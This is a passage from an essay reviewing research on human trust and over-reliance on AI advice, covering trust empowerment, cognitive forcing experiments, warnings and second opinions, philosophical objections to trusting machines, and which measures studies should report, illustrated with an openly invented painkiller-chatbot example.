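Dwyer, Basu and Marsh (2013) complain in *Reflections on Measuring the Trust Empowerment Potential of a Digital Environment* that research on digital trust favours trusting and treats distrust as a bad outcome. From the user's point of view, distrust may be just as valid, since it may be unwise to trade or cooperate in a particular situation. The idea builds on "trust enablement", in which users reach trust or distrust on their own terms. Dwyer (2011) explored this among strangers online in *Traces of Digital Trust*.

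*Thinking about Trust* (Marsh, Atele-Williams and colleagues, 2020) contrasts two ways to design for trust. In *trust enforcement*, designers collect information about something, combine it using a formula that users can't see, and tell users how much to trust the result. In *trust empowerment*, designers give users evidence that matters to them and let them decide. The argument for empowerment is that users should decide because they take the risk and the technology takes none.

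For the painkiller chatbot, enforcement might be a badge showing "Trust score: 94". Empowerment might mean showing how often the chatbot has been right about drug combinations, when its maker last updated the drug data, and whether a drug company paid for the service. The man could then decide whether the chatbot is good enough for his question. Marsh and colleagues point out that trusting someone too little for a particular task is not the same as distrusting them. They give the example of someone who trusts his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane.

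Atf and Lewis apply the same contrast to AI, and describe enforcement as presenting selective information to instil trust. But empowerment also requires somebody to choose which evidence to show, and Marsh and colleagues acknowledge that this choice can introduce bias. Users may also ignore the evidence. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most people ignored the links to sources. Designers who want people to check a system therefore need to do more than make checking possible.

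### Making people think first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that interrupts people to make them think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI helped them but misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

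The first forcing design required people to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. The second was a two-step advice task. The third made people wait 30 seconds while it displayed a message that the AI was processing the image. Other groups either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
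|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the suggestions (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance from 64 to 48 per cent, but people without AI still did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost on those meals when they used an AI with explanations.

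Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos describe a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The clearest evidence is that people found the forcing designs more complex, while the differences in trust and in wanting to use the system could be due to chance. Still, a dislike of forcing would not be surprising. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how Louise David and colleagues analyzed more than 100 studies and found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. In the study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, forcing also helped people more if they enjoy demanding thinking, so it may do least for those who are least inclined to check.

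In the table, forcing made people much more accurate when the AI was wrong but barely changed their overall accuracy, so they must have become less accurate when it was right. The averages imply a fall from about 72 to 67 per cent on those meals, a rough estimate that suggests some under-reliance. A 30-second delay would also add 50 minutes over 100 meals, and people would get about one more meal right if the delay worked as well as the forcing designs did on average.

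### When is friction worth it?

Whether forcing is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much each kind of mistake matters. Leaving time aside, it pays when:

e × d × H > (1 − e) × u × L

Here *e* is the AI's error rate, *d* is how much forcing improves people's accuracy when the AI is wrong, and *u* is how much it lowers their accuracy when the AI is right. *H* is the harm from following a wrong answer, and *L* is the harm from rejecting a right one.

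In the meal experiment, *e* was 0.25, *d* was 0.19 and *u* was about 0.05, so forcing was barely worth it if both mistakes did equal harm. If the AI were wrong only one time in fifty and people behaved the same way, following a wrong answer would have to do about 13 times as much harm as rejecting a right one for forcing to be worth it. That may be true of drug combinations but is unlikely for recipes. As AI systems improve, designers will have more reason to find the few questions where a check matters instead of slowing people down on every question.

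### Second opinions, warnings and questions

A second opinion is another way to make people reconsider. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments on this. When participants always saw a second opinion next to the AI's advice, they over-relied on the AI less but under-relied on it more. Whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI made no difference. When participants could choose when to ask another person, over-reliance fell in some cases without an increase in under-reliance.

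*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three changes to a chatbot's advice. One added a reminder to verify the information, another highlighted words the model had generated with low confidence, and the third left out the final answer so that people had to work it out from the reasoning. The 397 participants answered questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities, such as how many chickpeas there were. They received good and bad advice in equal amounts.

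On the law school questions, the simple reminder worked best because it reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. The other two changes helped people reject bad advice. People also followed less of the good advice with these changes, but that drop could be due to chance. None of the three significantly improved final accuracy on these questions. On the estimates, none improved appropriate reliance, and leaving out the answer increased under-reliance when the researchers counted any movement towards the advice as reliance.

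Each participant answered only two questions of each kind, so the study doesn't rule out that a reminder would lose its effect once people had seen it a hundred times. The researchers acknowledge this and compare it to alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore repeated warnings.

The main score in that study is the rate at which people follow good advice divided by the rate at which they follow bad advice. This ratio can improve even when people become no better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose they follow 60 per cent of good advice and 40 per cent of bad advice, which gives a ratio of 1.5. If a warning lowers both rates by 20 points, the ratio rises to 2, but the gap between the rates is still 20 points. A researcher who wants to encourage checking should therefore report both rates as well as the ratio.

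Newer forcing designs ask people to examine how an AI plans to do a task. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions. Another chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

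People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than people who answered the "what if" questions, but neither group differed significantly from the group without questions. The questions didn't significantly increase under-reliance or overall workload. People who answered both kinds of question rated them as more helpful than people who answered only one kind, but they weren't significantly more accurate. In separate interviews, one person complained that the "what if" questions "interrupted my thought process".

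A further analysis in the paper seems to contradict its main result. In this analysis, people who looked for assumptions had less than half the odds of accurate feedback, compared with people who had no questions. Accuracy was also higher on the tasks with errors, but the direct comparison shows lower accuracy on them. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had predicted mistakes instead of correct answers. If so, the evidence for asking about assumptions is stronger than the direct comparisons suggest.

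Prompting people to think more doesn't always improve their decisions. In their diabetes study, Chen and colleagues had the AI ask one group questions and had another group state their own confidence. Neither group became significantly more accurate. The researchers suspect that the extra effort and scrutiny may have reduced accuracy and trust, but the groups were too small to settle this.

Friction would burden people less if it appeared only when they needed it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried this by adapting explanations to the trust people reported. The chatbot could also answer the man's question about cough sweets right away, but ask about his blood pressure tablets before answering a question about painkillers.

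### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers think all four goals so far are based on a mistake, because people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, it is widely accepted that trust is more than reliance. People rely on a chair not to collapse, but many philosophers would deny that they trust it. Annette Baier's influential account distinguishes the two by how people can react to being let down. They may be disappointed when a chair collapses, but they can feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise.

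Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) applies this distinction to AI and objects to the European expert group's call for trustworthy AI. Ryan considers three accounts of trust. An *affective* account requires the trusted party to be able to act out of goodwill, and AI has no feelings. A *normative* account requires it to be responsible for what it does, and nobody can hold an AI responsible. AI does satisfy a *rational* account, which treats trust as a prediction based on past performance, but Ryan thinks this describes reliance rather than trust. He also worries that talk of trustworthy AI makes machines seem human and draws attention away from the people who build and use them.

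One reply uses a less demanding definition of trust, such as Lee and See's, which doesn't require goodwill. Zanotti and colleagues (2024) argue in *Keep trusting!* that trustworthiness in AI need not be the same as trustworthiness in people. It could combine reliability with features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. On this view, the man's attitude to the chatbot is worth studying even if the chatbot can't betray him. Ryan could object that the word "trust" still carries its human meaning. Researchers could test part of this claim by describing the same faulty chatbot as "trustworthy" to one group and "reliable" to another, then asking both groups who is to blame for a bad answer.

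Another reply is that people can trust the institutions behind the machine rather than the machine itself. *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) argues that the public can't assess individual AI systems, so people's trust depends on whether there seem to be adequate mechanisms to keep AI in general trustworthy. Air passengers similarly board planes without inspecting the engines. The paper distinguishes this from trust in the particular companies that make or use AI. This kind of trust can also be misplaced if the inspections are poor, and it doesn't help the man judge whether tonight's answer is right.

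Institutions matter even more when an AI agent can act by itself. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that people who misuse authority may face consequences themselves, which helps keep them careful, but when an AI system misuses authority, the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. The paper therefore bases trust on limits to what the system can do and on review of its actions, which it calls "structural trust". If the painkiller chatbot could also order medicines, it might need a pharmacist's approval for anything that interacts with the man's tablets, which would protect him however much he trusted the chatbot.

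### What should a study report?

The goal determines which result a study should report. Suppose a company tests four changes to the painkiller chatbot, each with 100 drug questions. All the figures are invented:

| Version | Trust (1 to 7) | Users' estimate of right answers | Right answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chatbot | 4.6 | 88 | 80 | 60 of 80 | 14 of 20 |
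| Warmer tone | 5.4 | 90 | 80 | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 |
| Notice stating the error rate | 4.2 | 80 | 80 | 56 of 80 | 13 of 20 |
| Question before each answer | 4.0 | 84 | 80 | 54 of 80 | 6 of 20 |
| Better model | 4.6 | 88 | 96 | 72 of 96 | 3 of 4 |

A company that wants more trust would report the trust ratings and choose the warmer tone, although that tone leads people to accept two more wrong answers. If the goal is calibration, the researchers have to compare users' estimates of how many answers are right with the actual number. The notice makes the estimate exact, but people still accept almost as many wrong answers as before.

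To judge whether the chatbot is trustworthy, the company needs its test results and evidence about how staff run it. The better model is more accurate even though users haven't noticed the improvement. Researchers who care about whether people check answers have to report how many right and how many wrong answers people accept. Asking a question before each answer cuts the number of wrong answers accepted from 14 to 6, but people also reject 6 more right ones.

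People accept the fewest wrong answers from the better model because it gives only four. They still accept three of those four, so they are no better at spotting an error. If the remaining errors are dangerous, the company may need both the better model and the question.

Someone who wants to stop talking about trust in machines can use most of the same figures but would change the questionnaire. They might replace "Do you trust this chatbot?" with "Would you act on this answer?" and "Who should be held responsible for a mistake?" If many people name the chatbot, the company has a problem that the trust ratings don't show.
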